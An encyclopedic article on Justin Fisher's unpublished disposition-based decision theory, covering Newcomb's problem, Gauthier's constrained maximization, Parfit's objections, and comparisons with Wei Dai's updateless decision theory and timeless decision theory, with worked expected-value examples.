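# Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory and its relation to updateless decision theory

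## Newcomb's problem and the first proposals to judge dispositions, 1969 to 2001

Disposition-based decision theory (DBDT) is a theory of rational choice that the philosopher Justin C. Fisher set out from 2002 onwards in a manuscript he never published. A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way in particular circumstances, and on Fisher's view an act is rational if it comes from the disposition that was best to have. In 2009 Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent chooses what is best according to its prior beliefs, without first updating on what it observes. Academic philosophers and writers on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, have since compared the two theories.

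Disposition-based decision theory and updateless decision theory both respond to Newcomb's problem, which decision theorists have argued over since 1969. Fisher's solution had a predecessor in the moral philosophy of the 1980s. The objections to that earlier proposal also apply to any later theory of the same kind.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle, and Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would one-box, and otherwise left it empty. The agent knows all of this.

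| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that you should choose the act whose performance is the best news about the outcome. To apply it, you weight each payoff by how likely it is given that you perform the act. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make:

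- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So by EDT, taking one box is much better, and it would still be better if the predictor were far less reliable. The philosopher David Lewis (1979) calculated in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that one-boxing is better by EDT once the predictor's average reliability exceeds 50.05%.

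Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that you should choose the act with the best expected causal consequences. The predictor has already acted, and nothing you do now can change whether the million is in the box. Your probability that it is there, q, is therefore the same whichever act you consider. Taking one box is worth q × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so CDT recommends taking both, which is worth $1,000 more whatever the value of q.

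The formal difference between the theories is small. EDT uses the probability that the million is there given that you take one box. In a 1972 letter to Lewis, Robert Stalnaker suggested instead using the probability of the conditional "if you were to take one box, the million would be there." Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed this proposal in print in 1978, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*.

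### Smoking, and a prisoner's dilemma with a twin

If Newcomb's problem were the only case, people who want the larger payoff might just adopt EDT. The usual argument against doing so is a thought experiment in which a gene causes both a liking for cigarettes and lung cancer, and smoking itself does no harm. Smokers get cancer more often than other people, but only because they are more likely to carry the gene. You enjoy smoking, don't know whether you have the gene, and must decide whether to quit.

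Smoking would be evidence that you have bad genes, so EDT seems to imply that you should abstain. But abstaining wouldn't change your genes, so you would lose the pleasure and run the same risk of cancer. Critics of EDT conclude that it confuses producing a good outcome with producing evidence of one. CDT implies that you should smoke, which they think is correct. As in Newcomb's problem, an act that does you no good is correlated with a state that does, but doesn't cause it.

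Defenders of EDT reply with the "tickle defense". The gene presumably works by giving people an urge to smoke. An agent who has noticed the urge already has evidence of having the gene, and smoking adds no further evidence. Preston Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, treats it as unsettled whether any version of this defense is sound, and holds that the force of the medical cases against EDT depends on whether one is.

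A third case is a problem for CDT. In a prisoner's dilemma, two people each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose the two are psychological twins, who think alike and know it. One twin's cooperation is then excellent evidence that the other cooperates too, so each should cooperate according to EDT. According to CDT, each should defect, because neither twin's choice influences the other's. Twins who follow CDT therefore both defect and do worse than if both had cooperated.

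Lewis argued that the prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb's problems, one for each prisoner. In his version, each prisoner may take $1,000, and each receives $1,000,000 if and only if the *other* leaves the $1,000 alone. Your partner's choice takes the place of the prediction. It doesn't have to come before yours, as long as you can't affect it, and nobody has to think of it as a prediction. The choice of a replica of you in a replica of your situation would serve as the prediction, and another person is a rough replica of you. Lewis used this argument against people who dismissed Newcomb's problem as a fantasy, since prisoner's dilemmas are common. He himself would defect in the prisoner's dilemma and take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

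Therefore, neither theory satisfies someone who wants to take one box, cooperate with the twin and go on smoking, unless the tickle defense works.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis reported that one-boxers taunt two-boxers by asking, "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" They ask this because one-boxers have millions while two-boxers have only thousands.

The standard reply, which Lewis took over from Gibbard and Harper, is that the two-boxers never had a chance at a million, because their opaque boxes were already empty when they chose. On this view, the predictor rewarded people it expected to choose irrationally, so their success doesn't show that one should choose as they did.

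Lewis did not think this settled the matter. He tried to show that even a one-boxer must accept the general point, by imagining a predictor who instead rewards whatever choice is irrational by EDT. But no such predictor is possible, because credibly promising a million for a choice makes that choice good news, and therefore rational by EDT. The one-boxer can therefore keep denying that anyone could openly reward irrationality in this way. Lewis called the result a standoff.

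Christopher Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, finds the standard reply unsatisfying because it shows only that CDT is consistent. A causal theorist will of course judge the acts that CDT favours to be the rational ones. A better reply would show that the taunt also applies to EDT, and Meacham discusses a betting case of Frank Arntzenius's that does this. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten baseball games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells you whether you will win it. EDT favours the Red Sox whichever you hear, because winning $2 is better than winning $1 and losing $1 is better than losing $2. So a follower of EDT always backs the Red Sox and should expect to lose $7 over the ten games. A follower of CDT ignores the prediction, always backs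 the Yankees and should expect to win $7.

A variant of Newcomb's problem in which the agent sees into both boxes also leaves followers of both theories poor. So even if the taunt has force, it doesn't favor EDT. The dispute has continued. *Richness and rationality* defends Lewis's view that the taunt doesn't settle the dispute. In a dialogue in Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, the two-boxer comes to hold that rational people are those who *create* wealth in the long run, whoever ends up holding it.

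Greene's diagnosis seems the most useful. It treats Newcomb's problem as an experiment whose result depends on what we vary. If we vary only the act and hold everything else fixed, including the prediction, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more. If we vary the agent's decision theory, the prediction varies too, and the theories that recommend taking one box make people rich. Both comparisons concern causes and effects, so one can favour one-boxing and keep a causal notion of consequences, provided one assesses something other than the single act.

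According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal decision theorists may grant that a rational person would prepare for Newcomb's problem by cultivating a disposition to one-box. But they still consider the act of one-boxing irrational when the person faces the choice.

### Gauthier's constrained maximization

David Gauthier rejected that last claim in *Morals by agreement* (1986). He had published a version of the central chapter the year before. The book is about morality, and in particular a challenge from Hobbes's character the Foole, who asks why it is rational to keep a fair agreement when you would gain by breaking it, even if it may be rational to *make* one.

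Gauthier responded by moving the test of rationality from acts to dispositions. By his criterion, which Greene quotes, a disposition to choose is rational if and only if the person who has it can expect its choices to yield at least as much utility as those of any other disposition. Fisher later corrected this formulation. Gauthier applied the criterion mainly to the prisoner's dilemma, where he compared two kinds of people. Straightforward maximizers do whatever is best for them on each occasion, so they keep a promise only if doing so benefits them. Constrained maximizers cooperate with those they expect to cooperate, so long as this leaves them better off than if nobody cooperated, and they defect against everyone else.

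Which is it better to be? Joseph Mintoff (1993), in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, sets out the argument. Let c be the value to you of mutual cooperation and d the lower value of mutual defection, and let p be the probability that the person you meet is a constrained maximizer. Assume that people can see each other's dispositions. As a straightforward maximizer you get d, because nobody will cooperate with you. As a constrained maximizer you expect

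p × c + (1 − p) × d,

which is greater than d whenever p is above zero. With the sums from Lewis's version of the dilemma, c is $1,000,000 and d is $1,000. If just one person in ten is a constrained maximizer, constraint is worth $100,900 and straightforward maximization $1,000. The person who reads your disposition before deciding how to treat you plays much the same part here as Newcomb's predictor.

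Mintoff points out that the argument needs strong assumptions, since it considers only two dispositions and treats them as transparent. (Gauthier had a second argument for people who are merely "translucent".) The definition of constrained maximizers also has a gap. If I will cooperate if and only if I expect you to, and you will cooperate if and only if you expect me to, it doesn't follow that either of us will, because we may each wait for the other. One could redefine constrained maximizers as people who cooperate with constrained maximizers, but that definition is circular.

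Even if these problems can be fixed, Gauthier would have shown only that it is good to be a constrained maximizer, which a causal theorist could accept. He also needed the claim that it is rational to *act* as one when defecting would benefit the agent more. Stephen Darwall (1986), in *Rational Agent, Rational Act*, calls this premise the Inheritance Principle and quotes Gauthier's statement that if a fully rational person's "dispositions to choose are rational then surely her choices are also rational".

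Duncan MacIntosh (1989), in *Two Gauthiers?*, challenges this with a dilemma in which you move second. Your partner has seen that you are a constrained maximizer and has already cooperated, so you no longer need the disposition. If you can drop it, the best disposition to have from then on is straightforward maximization, and by the Inheritance Principle you should defect. Gauthier could insist that the disposition is permanent, since nobody would trust one that you could drop. MacIntosh grants that this gives you a reason to want a permanent disposition and that adopting one is rational, but he holds that the acts it leads to are still irrational.

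### Parfit's threat-ignorer

Derek Parfit had already attacked the same premise in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. He restated the objection and answered Gauthier's replies in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, an essay he finished in 1994 and published in 2001.

Two people live on a desert island, and each can see the other's dispositions. One has a bomb and has become a threat-fulfiller, hoping to enslave the other by threatening to set it off. The best thing the other can do is become a threat-ignorer. This is the only defence, since there is no point in threatening someone who will visibly take no notice. But in a momentary lapse, the bomber threatens to blow them both up unless the other hands over a coconut. On Gauthier's view it is rational to refuse, even knowing that refusal means death for both.

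Gauthier at first accepted this, writing "We are unmoved" in *Morals by agreement*. He later weakened his view, holding that it is rational to act on a disposition only if you still have reason to believe that acquiring it made your life go better. The threat-ignorer about to die over a coconut no longer has that reason, so it can be rational to hand the coconut over.

Parfit then changed the story. Suppose the disposition to ignore threats once saved the agent's life. Acquiring it made that life go better as a whole, so on the revised view the agent should still refuse and die, even though a rescue party has just landed on the beach and giving up the coconut would mean freedom within the hour. Gauthier could avoid this conclusion by requiring that the disposition be beneficial at the time of the act. But then his view would no longer support keeping agreements, the case he most cared about.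 Being trustworthy helps you while you negotiate an agreement, but when the time comes to keep it, and you could break it quickly and in secret, you would be better off without the disposition.

So whether a disposition is good to have depends greatly on when one asks. The same is true in Newcomb's problem, where it is better to be a one-boxer before the prediction but a two-boxer once the predictor has filled the box or left it empty.

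Parfit's other main example, from Thomas Schelling, avoids this timing problem. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, the robber sees that threats are now useless, and everyone is safer. Gauthier agreed that taking the drug is rational and said that the mad behaviour is rational too, since it convinces the robber. Parfit then changed the case so that the robber watches the man take the drug and knows what it does, which means the behaviour itself achieves nothing. The man burns his manuscripts *because* he wants to preserve them. The disposition is worth having at that very moment, so Gauthier's view still makes the burning rational. This seems to be the harder case for Gauthier, because changing the date at which the disposition is judged would not help him.

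Darwall traces the disagreement to where a theory of rationality starts. If it starts from an aim, such as having one's life go well, then one can judge acts and dispositions separately by that aim, and there is no reason to expect the two results to match. Parfit thought of rationality this way. The Inheritance Principle has independent force only for someone who starts from a picture of the ideally rational person and derives from it which acts are rational. Gauthier wanted to argue in that direction, but he picked out the rational person's dispositions by their utility, a standard that applies just as well to acts.

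Gauthier also argued from nuclear deterrence that if it is rational to adopt a policy of retaliating when attacked, one cannot consistently reject the acts that the policy requires. In his view, a deterrer whose threat has failed should carry it out, because the policy's expected utility depended on her willingness to do so. He thus judged the act by the policy's expected utility before the attack, even after the threat has failed. Dai's theory would later make similar reasoning general.

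Lewis and Parfit both rejected the inference. Parfit answered that the intention or the disposition made the policy work, and that the acts are "merely the unwelcome side-effects". Someone can want it to be true that the acts will happen and still think them irrational. By the same reasoning, the one-boxer's act of leaving the $1,000 does nothing to earn the million, and the lost $1,000 is just a side effect of having been the kind of person the predictor rewards.

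## Fisher's theory and its verdicts, 2002 to 2005

Justin Fisher began presenting disposition-based decision theory as a graduate student at the University of Arizona. His *Curriculum Vitae* (Fisher, 2022) lists four talks on it: at a summer workshop for graduate students in Tucson in June 2002, at a Tucson workshop on decision-making in March 2004, to the Society for Exact Philosophy in May 2004, and at the Australian National University in July 2005. The list uses current titles, and Fisher notes that the original ones may have differed, so the theory may not yet have had its name in 2002.

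Fisher never published the paper. It isn't among the publications in his CV or the selected papers he was still preparing in 2022, and his staff page at Southern Methodist University doesn't list it either. But the manuscript circulated online, and LessWrong readers quoted passages from it starting in 2009.

In the abstract of *Disposition-Based Decision Theory*, Fisher treats Gauthier's view as an earlier version of the same theory. He finds "important problems" in Gauthier's formulation and offers a more defensible one. He doesn't name the problems there, but one may be that Gauthier's criterion doesn't specify when to evaluate dispositions, since Fisher's version adds a date. Parfit had shown that the best disposition to have can change over time.

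### The critical point

Fisher calls this date the critical point and defines it as the most recent time before the choice that "would have been a natural opportunity for the normal shaping of dispositions".

Much depends on what counts as "natural" and "normal". Normal shaping presumably includes upbringing, practice and habit, but not a sudden change of heart in front of the two boxes. If such a change counted, the critical point in Newcomb's problem would fall after the prediction, and from then on it is better to be a two-boxer. Fisher rules this out by placing the critical point before the agent's visit to the predictor. In short scenarios generally, he places it before the first event in the standard description.

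Fisher also held that we should assess the rationality of dispositions to choose, not of the choices themselves. This view, his definition and his verdicts on cases suggest the following procedure. Only the definition of the critical point is in Fisher's words, and the rest is a reconstruction.

1. Describe the scenario, including what the agent can do and what causes what.
2. Find the critical point.
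3. For each disposition the agent could have had from the critical point onwards, work out the expected causal consequences of having it.
4. Call an act rational if the disposition with the best consequences yields it.

The causal reading of the consequences is also an inference, but a fairly safe one. If Fisher were ranking dispositions by their value as *news*, it would hardly matter whether the critical point came before or after the prediction, because a one-boxing disposition is good news at either time.

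The definition may also let Fisher answer Parfit's case of the man who takes a drug to foil a robber and then burns his own manuscripts, which changing the date alone did not solve. Taking a drug isn't a normal way of shaping dispositions, so if Fisher compares only the dispositions that a person could have acquired normally, he excludes the drug-induced madness. He could then say that taking the drug was rational and burning the manuscripts was not.

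### Newcomb's problem

Suppose again that the predictor is right 99% of the time. The critical point comes before the prediction, so the agent's disposition can affect what the predictor puts in the opaque box. The one-boxing disposition is worth $990,000 and the two-boxing disposition $11,000, so taking one box is rational under DBDT.

EDT gives the same figures, although Fisher's reasoning is causal. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) explains why with a causal diagram, in which one arrow runs from the agent's disposition to the act and another from the disposition to the prediction. A causal decision theorist evaluates an act by cutting the arrow that leads to it. The act then varies while the disposition and the prediction stay fixed, so two-boxing always comes out $1,000 ahead. Fisher instead varies the disposition, which causes both the act and the prediction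 to change. A follower of EDT cuts no arrows and treats the act as evidence of the disposition, and therefore of the prediction. If people always act on their dispositions, the one-boxers are just the people with the one-boxing disposition, so grouping people by act gives the same figures as grouping them by disposition.

The match is only exact on that assumption. Suppose people act against their disposition 10% of the time, half of them have each disposition, and the predictor detects the disposition with 99% accuracy but can't foresee the lapses. Then:

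| | One box | Both boxes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value of the disposition (DBDT) | $990,100 | $10,900 |
| Value of the act as news (EDT) | $892,000 | $109,000 |

Taking one box is now weaker evidence of a full box, because some of the people who do it are two-boxers having a lapse. The one-boxing *disposition* is still about as valuable as before. It is worth $100 more, because one time in ten its owner slips and also takes the $1,000. Under DBDT, the slip is still irrational, because the act doesn't come from the best disposition.

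### Smoking

Fisher claimed that his theory correctly recommends one-boxing without also recommending giving up harmless cigarettes. A theory that recommended both would have no obvious advantage over EDT.

People have their genes from conception and form their habits later, so the gene in the smoking case comes before the critical point. No disposition a person could have from that point on affects whether they carry the gene.

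Some invented numbers show how this works. Let the pleasure of smoking be worth 10 and let cancer cost 1,000. One person in five has the gene, and 80% of carriers get cancer, against 5% of everyone else. The chance of cancer for someone who doesn't know whether they carry the gene is

0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.2,

and it stays at 0.2 whichever disposition they have. A disposition to smoke is therefore worth 10 − 200 = −190, and a disposition to abstain is worth −200. Smoking is rational.

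If a quarter of people smoke, and half of smokers but only a tenth of abstainers have the gene, then 42.5% of smokers and 12.5% of abstainers get cancer. Using these figures, as EDT seems to require, gives smoking a value of −415 and abstaining a value of −125. A defender of EDT needs the tickle defense to avoid ranking smoking below abstaining, but Fisher doesn't.

The smoking case differs from Newcomb's problem in the direction of causation. The disposition to one-box causes the prediction, whereas the gene causes the disposition to smoke. This seems to matter more than the date of the critical point, because even if we moved that point back to before conception, giving someone a different attitude to cigarettes would not give them different genes.

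### The twin

Fisher's third verdict is that it is rational to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma with someone psychologically similar. He observed that people disposed to cooperate in such dilemmas reliably do much better than people disposed to defect. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, counts this dilemma among the cases that motivated both Gauthier and Fisher.

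In Schwarz's version the police have arrested a woman and her clone, neither of whom cares what happens to the other. If both confess, each gets five years in prison. If both stay silent, each gets one year. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years.

It is less clear here than in Newcomb's problem how Fisher gets his verdict by causal reasoning. The woman's disposition doesn't cause her clone's. If we change only hers and hold the clone's fixed, she does better by confessing whatever the clone does, saving one year if the clone stays silent and five if the clone confesses. Placing the critical point before the arrest doesn't solve this problem by itself.

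A common cause does help. The two women think alike because the same things shaped them, such as their genes and, let us suppose, a shared upbringing. If the critical point comes before those influences took effect, then whatever would have disposed one of them to stay silent would have disposed the other to do the same. The comparison is then between a world in which both are disposed to stay silent and each serves one year, and a world in which both are disposed to confess and each serves five, so the rational act is to stay silent.

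The similarity needn't be perfect. Let r be the probability that the shared influences give the clone the same disposition as the woman. The expected prison terms are:

- Silent disposition: r × 1 + (1 − r) × 10 = 10 − 9r years
- Confessing disposition: r × 5 + (1 − r) × 0 = 5r years

Silence is better when r is above 10/14, or about 71%. At 90% the figures are 1.9 years and 4.5 years.

This account is a reconstruction, and it raises a problem for the definition of the critical point. Suppose the two prisoners grew up together but have lived apart for ten years, during which each had ordinary opportunities to become more or less cooperative. The *most recent* natural opportunity for shaping the woman's disposition then affects only her, and the case for silence disappears, even if the two still think alike. Fisher could reply that the standard description mentions no such opportunities and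 that we shouldn't add them. But then the verdict depends on how one describes the scenario, as well as on what the prisoners are like. Newcomb's problem is easier for Fisher because the predictor responds to the agent's own disposition, so no second person's psychology has to change along with it.

### What people use "rational" for

Fisher did not expect these verdicts to persuade causal decision theorists. In his abstract he grants that the traditional arguments from intuition give no strong reason to prefer either theory. Schwarz, who defends CDT, similarly says that in blackmail cases each side finds the other's advice absurd and neither can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

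Fisher therefore proposed asking what purposes people commonly use a notion of rationality for, and which theory's notion serves those purposes better. He regarded the first question as empirical, and on the second he concluded that DBDT's notion serves them better.

He later defended a general method of this kind under the name pragmatic conceptual analysis. In *The Authority of Pragmatic Conceptual Analysis*, he argues that we should apply a concept under whatever conditions would best let it keep delivering the benefits it has regularly delivered. When philosophers discussed his *Meanings and Methodologies* (2012) online, he used free will as one example. He wrote that someone may define free will so strictly that nobody could have it, but that this notion isn't very useful. A notion of free will that is compatible with our choices having causes can serve the purposes for which we want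 the concept.

Calling an act rational or irrational may have a corresponding use. Suppose a boy breaks a promise to a friend for a small gain that nobody will ever discover, and his mother tells him that this was stupid. Her remark can't change the act, but it can change what sort of person he becomes and whether people trust him in future. If she spoke as a causal decision theorist, she might have to say that breaking the promise was rational on that occasion, which would be a bad lesson. If much of our talk about rationality is praise and criticism that shapes later conduct, there is a good case for a notion of rationality that tracks which dispositions are worth having.

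But people also use the word "rational" when they ask for advice about a choice already in front of them. Someone who has met the predictor will get $1,000 more by following the advice to take both boxes, whatever the predictor put in the closed one. So Fisher needs to show that shaping dispositions is the more important use of the word, and that other words don't already serve that purpose. The mother could have called her son dishonest without mentioning rationality. Schwarz makes a related point about design, that a causal decision theorist who cares what happens to others will cooperate with a twin, and that one with enough pride will refuse to pay a blackmailer. If morality and pride already produce the useful behaviour, we don't need the word "rational" to produce it.

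Past benefits may also be poor evidence for choosing between CDT and DBDT. The two theories recommend the same act in most everyday decisions, such as whether to carry an umbrella, so the benefits of calling such acts rational don't favour either theory. The evidence has to come from promises, threats and cooperation, where other people respond to what we are like.

### Praising a disposition and praising an act

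The causal theorist's main reply, which critics had already made to Gauthier, is that the question of which dispositions to cultivate is separate from the question of which act to choose.

Schwarz puts this in terms of "binding" in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*. If you know that you will face Newcomb's problem and can bind yourself in advance to take one box, you should. But when the boxes are in front of you, he argues, you will not *decide* to take one box, because you have made yourself into an automaton that carries out a plan. A rational agent might therefore end up one-boxing without one-boxing ever being a rational decision. According to Schwarz, theorists such as Fisher go further and tell an agent who is not an automaton to choose an act deliberately, because agents who do well are disposed to choose it. Schwarz sees no good reason to take that step.

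Chappell's *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* argues for the same separation with a variant of Parfit's island. In it, Joe, who is disposed to ignore threats, dies after his neighbour Tom threatens him by mistake. Chappell concludes that Joe's disposition was good to have and that acting on it was disastrously foolish. Fisher seems committed to calling Joe's last act rational, assuming Joe could also have learned to ignore threats in some normal way, because before Tom's mistake no other disposition would have served Joe better.

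Chappell's other example is a weaker objection to Fisher. A demon tortures anyone whose rational capacities exceed some low threshold, so people would be better off being less rational, though this would hardly improve their reasoning. The demon responds to how people think, but Fisher compares dispositions to *choose*, so he can agree that someone below the threshold reasons badly.

Defining what decision theory is about is too quick a way to settle the matter. In a more recent LessWrong discussion, *functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, a critic holds that decision theories are about which decisions are wise, and that desirable dispositions belong to some other inquiry. A respondent accuses the critic of trying to "define your way to victory". Fisher at least offers evidence on the point by appealing to how people use the concept, and a causal theorist can answer with evidence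 about advice.

Fisher might also reply that the two jobs can't be separated as neatly as the causal theorist needs. If "disposition" just means what you would do in a given situation, nobody can have the one-boxing disposition and then take both boxes, so nobody can follow advice to do so. The causal theorist can answer that a disposition is only a general tendency, just as an honest person may still tell an occasional lie. On that reading, it makes sense to advise someone to be the kind of person who takes one box but to take both on the day, though this would be very hard to do against a predictor who is right 99% of the time.

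Even someone who agrees to judge dispositions has to say which situations to judge them in. Schwarz illustrates this with a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge. The boxes look the same as in the original Newcomb's problem, but the demon has put the million in the opaque box only if it predicts that you would take *both* boxes in the original problem. Everyone should take both boxes here, but those who would take one box in the original problem will usually leave with $1,000, and those who would take both will usually leave with $1,001,000.

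If the demon is also right 99% of the time, and you are equally likely to face either problem, a one-boxing disposition is worth $500,500 on average and a two-boxing disposition $501,000. Fisher defines the critical point relative to a scenario description, which suggests that he would count only the consequences within Newcomb's problem and still recommend one box. But parents and teachers shape dispositions for a whole life, and if calling a disposition "rational" is meant to help them, ignoring its effects outside that problem is odd. A reader of Schwarz's blog replied that people judge each other's trustworthiness every day, while demons who punish it are rare. If so, the one-boxer's kind of disposition does better over a lifetime, but this depends on what the world is like.

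## Wei Dai's updateless theory and the LessWrong dispute over Fisher, 2009 to 2011

Fisher had to say when to judge a disposition and in which situations. Wei Dai's theory avoids both questions, because it ranks an agent's responses by what the agent believed before it observed anything. Dai posted the theory on LessWrong in August 2009 as *Towards a New Decision Theory*, and it later became known as updateless decision theory. He wrote that he was combining ideas from the forum with a few of his own. He saw little hope that the site's founder, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, would soon publish his timeless decision theory (TDT).

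### Choosing the output of a program

Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, a program S. It receives an input X, which contains all the AI's memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. It chooses Y by computing what would follow if S returned each possible output on input X.

Any program that calls S with X will get Y back. If another program always gives the same output as S, then choosing S's output also settles that program's output, even if the two never interact. Dai treats the physical universe as one more program, with S running somewhere inside it. So the choice also settles what a predictor's accurate model of S will output and what a twin who reasons the same way will do.

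In the simplest case, the agent decides as follows:

1. List the programs that the universe might be, with a probability for each and a utility for each way it might run.
2. For each possible output Y, estimate how those programs would run if S returned Y on input X.
3. Return the output with the highest expected utility.

An ordinary Bayesian agent that observed X would first rule out every universe in which X doesn't occur and raise the probabilities of the rest. Dai's agent never does this, but the difference usually doesn't affect its choice. If nothing in a universe depends on what S would do on input X, that universe runs the same way whatever Y is, so it has no bearing on which Y the agent chooses.

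The agent can still learn from experience. In one of Dai's examples, an AI watches balls drawn from an urn with five red and five white balls, and states the probability of red before each draw. After one red ball, the answer with the best expected score is 4/9, the same answer a Bayesian would give. UDT differs from Bayesian updating only when what the agent would do after one observation affects what happens in a universe where it observes something else.

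### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong writer, had introduced a problem of this kind in March 2009, according to Issa Rice's *Timeline of decision theory*. A reliable predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. In Dai's version, Omega asks you for $100 if the coin lands heads. If it lands tails, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would have paid on heads. The question is whether you should pay after the coin has landed heads.

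Once you know the result, paying costs $100 and brings nothing. It isn't even good news, since you already know that you won't get the $10,000. So CDT and EDT both tell you to refuse. Dai's agent instead weighs both results as it would have before the toss. If the AI starts with $100 and Omega is never wrong, the expected balances are:

- Pay on heads: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $10,100 = $5,050
- Refuse on heads: 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $100 = $100

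Paying is better by $4,950, so the agent pays, knowing that it will get nothing back. If Omega is equally accurate about people who pay and people who refuse, its accuracy only has to exceed 50.5% for paying to be better.

A comment under Dai's post considered a simpler rule, "do what my creator would want me to do". The AI would imagine its creator writing a table with the best output for every input, then look up the entry for its own input. An AI following this rule would also pay, because its creator would have wanted that when writing the program. The rule closely resembles Fisher's theory, with the time of programming as the critical point.

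### From acts to policies

In February 2010 Dai revised the theory in a post called *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)*. The agent had originally chosen an act for the input it had received. Dai's revision, as Rice's timeline records, has it compare policies instead, which are rules that assign an act to every observation it might make.

A coordination problem shows why this matters. Suppose two copies of an agent are in separate rooms. One sees a red lamp and the other a green lamp, and each must press a left or a right button. Each gets $100 if they press different buttons and nothing otherwise.

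Under the first version of UDT, the copy with the red lamp asks what would follow if S returned "left" on red. The answer depends on what S returns on green, which the copy hasn't worked out, so the two buttons look equally good. If S always breaks ties by choosing left, both copies press left and get nothing.

Under the revised version, each copy compares four policies: left on both colours, right on both, left on red and right on green, and the reverse. The last two earn the money. Both copies make the same comparison and break the tie in the same way, so they choose the same policy, and each takes the action that policy assigns to the colour it sees.

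A policy is much like a disposition in Fisher's sense, except that it covers every situation at once. The difference matters in Schwarz's Newcomb's Revenge, where a demon rewards people who would take both boxes in the original Newcomb problem. Fisher apparently judges the original problem by itself and recommends taking one box. A UDT agent weighs the two problems by their prior probabilities. With the 99% accuracy assumed earlier, it would take both boxes in the original problem if the two problems were equally likely, but only one box if the original had a probability above about 50.03%.

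### How Fisher's answer depends on the date

Fisher gave his talks years before Nesov posed counterfactual mugging, so his verdict has to be derived from his definition of the critical point.

If the whole episode takes one afternoon, it is easy to derive from Fisher's theory that paying is rational. In short scenarios he puts the critical point before the first event, which here is the coin toss, and at that point a disposition to pay is worth $4,950 more than a disposition to refuse.

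But suppose Omega tossed the coin and made its prediction ten years ago, and only now asks you to pay. In those ten years, you have had ordinary opportunities to become more or less willing to pay. The most recent came after the prediction, when a disposition to pay could no longer earn you anything, so by Fisher's general definition you should refuse.

The same thing happens in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. Suppose the predictor puts $1 million in the large box only if it expects you to see the money and still leave the $1,000 in the other box. If you see the million, then under both CDT and EDT you should take both boxes. But if the predictor is 99% accurate, a policy of leaving the $1,000 when the large box is full and taking it when the large box is empty has an expected value of $990,010 before you see the boxes, compared with $11,000 for always taking both.

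| | Judged before the toss or prediction | Judged afterwards, knowing the result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counterfactual mugging: pay rather than refuse | $4,950 better | $100 worse |
| Transparent boxes: leave the $1,000 rather than take it | $979,010 better | $1,000 worse |

UDT always gives the answer in the first column. DBDT gives it only if the critical point comes early enough, and that isn't sufficient. By the time you choose, you know that the coin landed heads. If we use this knowledge to rank the dispositions you could have had before the toss, the disposition to pay still looks $100 worse. Fisher would therefore also have to use the odds as they stood at the critical point. On that reading, his theory ignores what the agent has learned since the critical point, while Dai's agent doesn't update on anything it has learned.

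### Tyler's link

Six days after Dai's post, Yudkowsky summarized TDT in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. He illustrated it with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to multiply 123 by 456. You may know exactly how each is built and still not know the answer. If you learn that the one on Mars shows 56,088, you can infer what the one on Venus shows, although neither affects the other. Yudkowsky therefore added the result of the computation to the causal diagram, as if it were a cause of both displays. A TDT agent treats its own decision as such a result, and chooses as though it controlled every copy and simulation of the computation it runs.

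Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) presents a theory (TDT) that recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem, cooperating in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and giving the causal answer in a problem resembling the smoking case. Fisher had claimed the same three verdicts for his disposition-based theory. Yudkowsky acknowledged in his summary that TDT had open problems, and thought that Nesov and Dai might have solved one of them with updateless decision theory.

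Tim Tyler, a LessWrong commenter, linked Fisher's paper under the summary, wrote "We already have Disposition-Based Decision Theory", and asked whether TDT added anything. A defender of TDT answered that people had discussed dispositions since the start of the debate over Newcomb's problem. The defender said TDT was new because it included the unknown results of computations in causal diagrams and worked out what would happen if those results were different.

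Dai's August post doesn't mention Fisher, and he published it before Tyler posted this link. Dai had also sent an email in March 2006 that he later called a "proto-UDT". These dates suggest that he developed the theory independently, though they don't show whether he had seen Fisher's paper.

### A prediction made before you were born

Gary Drescher, who had discussed Newcomb's problem in his book *Good and Real* (2006), raised the most serious objection. Suppose the predictor examined the state of the universe before you were born, or before humans evolved, and worked out from it what you would do. Your first opportunity to acquire a disposition comes after the prediction. By Fisher's definition, the critical point is then too late to affect the prediction, so you should take both boxes, even though people who take one box still end up richer.

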